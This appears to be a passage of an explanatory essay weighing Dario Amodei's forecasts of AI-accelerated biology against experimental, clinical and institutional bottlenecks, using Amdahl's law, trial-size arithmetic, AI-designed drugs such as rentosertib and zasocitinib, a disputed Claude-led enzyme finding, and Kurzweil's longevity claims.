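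Amodei concedes to critics of the singularity that cells and animals grow at their own speed, and that scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can plan the next. He adds that biological data are often too noisy to isolate the effect of interest, and that some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in intelligence would extend predictions only slightly. Laws and institutions slow progress further. He therefore rejects the idea of an instant singularity and doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He also thinks uploading will probably not happen within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, even with powerful AI.

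McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, thinks Amodei gives too little attention to the tools that biologists lack. Most experiments in molecular biology require putting a new gene into a cell, which takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium, so biologists have to try it. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to 10 cents, but it stopped falling around 2020, so laboratories still have to spend money and time making every new protein that an AI designs. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to find out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. A robot would not have noticed the oily film in the dish, even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

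But AI could help with several of McCarty's remedies. Biologists could replace the usual laboratory bacterium, which divides every 20 minutes, with one from a salt marsh that divides every 9.4 minutes. They could also find ways to copy genes without living cells, or make DNA more cheaply. McCarty disagrees with Amodei mainly about order. He thinks biologists have to speed up experiments and collect better data before AI can be of much use, whereas Amodei expects AI to do much of that work itself.

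Others think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objects that AI could become far more capable than the system he describes, and asks how anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks have no workaround. Nobody can be, but forecasters cannot predict when an unknown workaround will be found, so the known bottlenecks are a better place to start.

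### How much a fixed step limits the whole

Suppose a share f of a project's time cannot be shortened, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those years cannot be shortened, AI can save at most four years, however intelligent it is. The project would then take six years, which is 1.67 times as fast. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

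| Share that cannot be shortened | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |

To make a single project ten times as fast, AI would have to reduce the fixed share to 10 per cent or less and do everything else instantly.

However, Amodei's forecast is about the progress of a whole field. A company that starts ten projects at once will finish ten times as many as one that starts a single project, even if each still takes six years. This is why he emphasizes discoveries that do not depend on one another. Running projects in parallel helps less when each depends on the results of the one before. If every round of testing in patients takes six years, researchers can complete only one round in ten years, however many drugs they test. Ten times as many trials would also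 need about ten times as many patients and doctors.

AI could reduce the fixed share itself. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect the benefit. His argument fits the standard formula, under which a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, where d is the average benefit divided by the typical spread between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, whereas a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. As proof that an effective treatment can be approved quickly, Amodei cites the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised within a year of the start of the pandemic.

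But a trial also has to show whether a drug is safe. A side effect that harms one person in a thousand has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people who take the drug, but only a 5 per cent chance among 50. The vaccine trials had tens of thousands of volunteers and produced results quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. Better drugs will not reduce the number of people needed to find rare harms, or the time needed to find harms that develop slowly.

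AI could also save time by predicting which drugs will fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better models of cells raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, although each successful trial would take as long as before.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib shows how these times add up for one drug. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that scars the lungs. The company used one AI program to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. Cancer researchers knew TNIK well, but nobody had targeted it in this disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from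 choosing the target to having a molecule ready for the last tests before human trials. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company now averages 13 months from the start of a project to that stage, compared with two and a half to four years in the industry.

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues reported the drug's phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 per cent of patients in each dose group had an adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

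The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath, which usually falls as the disease advances. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, with a combined uncertainty of roughly 130 either way, so the drug may have no effect on the lungs. The highest dose also had the best result of the three tested. The result was still good enough to justify the larger trial that Xu and colleagues recommended.

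That larger trial began in 2026. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) says the trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. If half receive the drug and half a placebo, and results vary as much between patients as before, the uncertainty will shrink to about a third of what it was, and a difference of 119 millilitres would be clear. The first patient took the drug in September. The lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of the trial "under favorable conditions".

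Insilico took 30 months from the start of the project to its first human test. The phase 2a trial began in June 2023, and any approval will come at least six and a quarter years after that. This period excludes the earlier safety trials in healthy people. Human testing and review will therefore take more than 70 per cent of the total time. Even if the AI had done all its work instantly, the whole process would have been at most 1.4 times as fast.

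Yet treatment takes up only about a fifth of those six and a quarter years, with each patient taking the drug for 12 weeks in the first trial and 52 in the second. Recruiting patients for the first trial took up to nine months, and two years passed between its last patient finishing and the second trial's first dose. Companies also have to raise money, prepare applications and wait for regulators. AI could help with much of this, for example by finding suitable patients and drafting documents, but hospitals, investors and regulators would also have to change how they work. For this drug, the limits that Amodei attributes to human institutions matter more than the speed of biology.

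Takeda's zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. In 2025 Insilico wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Zasocitinib, which BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI, has since succeeded in large phase 3 trials. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two of them, 61.3 and 51.9 per cent of patients improved by at least 90 per cent after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on a placebo. In another trial, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times as many as on the rival drug Sotyktu. Takeda expects the American regulator's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

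Zasocitinib is good evidence that software can help chemists design a better molecule, but weaker evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease, because Sotyktu already acted on the same protein. It also shows the limit of Amodei's argument about effective drugs. Its benefit is so large that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show that it beats a placebo, but Takeda's application uses results from nearly 3,000. Psoriasis is also unusually easy to study, since doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

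### The enzyme discovery of September 2026

Much of Amodei's argument depends on AI discovering new tools, and on 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery it hoped would become one. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

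The pattern resembles CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Biologists were at roughly this stage with CRISPR in 1987. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude had spotted the repeats beside it.

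Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had studied the system for four years and found the same pattern more than a year earlier, but had not yet published it. The team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, or that his work had helped guide Claude to the result. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication.

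No public evidence shows that Mestre's work reached Claude's agents. If they worked without it, they found in less than a day a pattern that specialists considered worth years of study. Otherwise, the search is much weaker evidence of what AI can discover. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the exact instructions it gave the agents, which it left out of its report.

Even if Claude found the pattern independently, the search was the part of the work best suited to AI, because the DNA was already in a database. Finding out what the system does requires laboratory experiments. The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, is using AI in a similar way. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents that take over slow analysis and coordination so that human researchers can focus on discoveries.

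### Will lifespans grow by a year each year?

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity" by about 2029. From then on, he says, people who look after themselves will get back a year of life expectancy for each year they live, and soon more than a year. A critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (not Amodei's essay of the same title), quotes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that some of them would "absolutely" live to 500. It also cites his 2009 claim that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which did not happen.

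An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age, so it rises by about 9 per cent a year. To cancel that rise, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every adult age by about 8 per cent every year. Someone who turned 66 would then face the same risks as at 65 and could expect to live just as many more years. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate fell from 869 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 722 in 2024, or about 0.8 per cent a year, so progress would have to become roughly ten times as fast.

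Amodei also hopes for a tenfold acceleration. Kurzweil's date therefore requires all of that acceleration to reach patients by 2029, and to reduce deaths as much as it speeds up discovery. But treatments that save many lives in 2029 must pass their trials before then. Rentosertib, which has already reached its final trial, would get to patients in 2029 or 2030 if everything went well, and it treats one uncommon disease.

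Curing diseases one at a time also lengthens life less than people might expect. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths, so eliminating it would cut the death rate by about a fifth, the same reduction as being about two and a half years younger. The survivors would still age, and most would die of something else not much later. To keep pace with Kurzweil's forecast, doctors would need an advance of that size roughly every two and a half years, indefinitely.

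Amodei suggests that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150. He argues that this is "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood. Suppose 40 per cent of people die at the age of two and everyone else dies at 66. Life expectancy would be about 40. If all the children survived, it would rise to 66, although no adult would live any longer. Reaching 150 by lowering death rates alone would require halving them about nine times, to around a five-hundredth of today's level at every adult age, so in practice researchers would have to slow ageing itself.

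Amodei acknowledges that continuing the rise in life expectancy would need different treatments, but he expects science to find a way, because any smooth trend in something complex combines many different causes. Kurzweil makes the same argument about computing, where each new technology took over from the last. But computing had a single measure that improved throughout, whereas life expectancy at birth combines the survival of children and of old people, and progress in saving children is little evidence of progress in keeping old people alive. Amodei gives better evidence when he notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that biology sets no universal limit near a human lifespan, but not that a drug can raise the human limit.

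Such a drug would take longer to test than any other. A rat lives for two or three years, so researchers can soon see whether a drug has lengthened its life, but a similar trial in people would take decades. Amodei therefore thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biological measure of ageing that responds within months. Several "ageing clocks" already estimate a person's age from the chemistry of their cells or blood, and Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered the estimates of six of them. But a drug can change a clock's reading without slowing ageing. Insilico had also picked TNIK partly because it features in such clocks, which makes the lower readings less surprising. Researchers can check a clock only by following people until they can see whether those whose readings fell live longer.

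Official statistics should show fairly soon whether Kurzweil was right, although the gains might appear first among people who can afford the newest treatments. A single good year will not be enough to confirm his forecast. The American death rate fell by about 9 per cent in 2022, for example, but only because the pandemic was receding.
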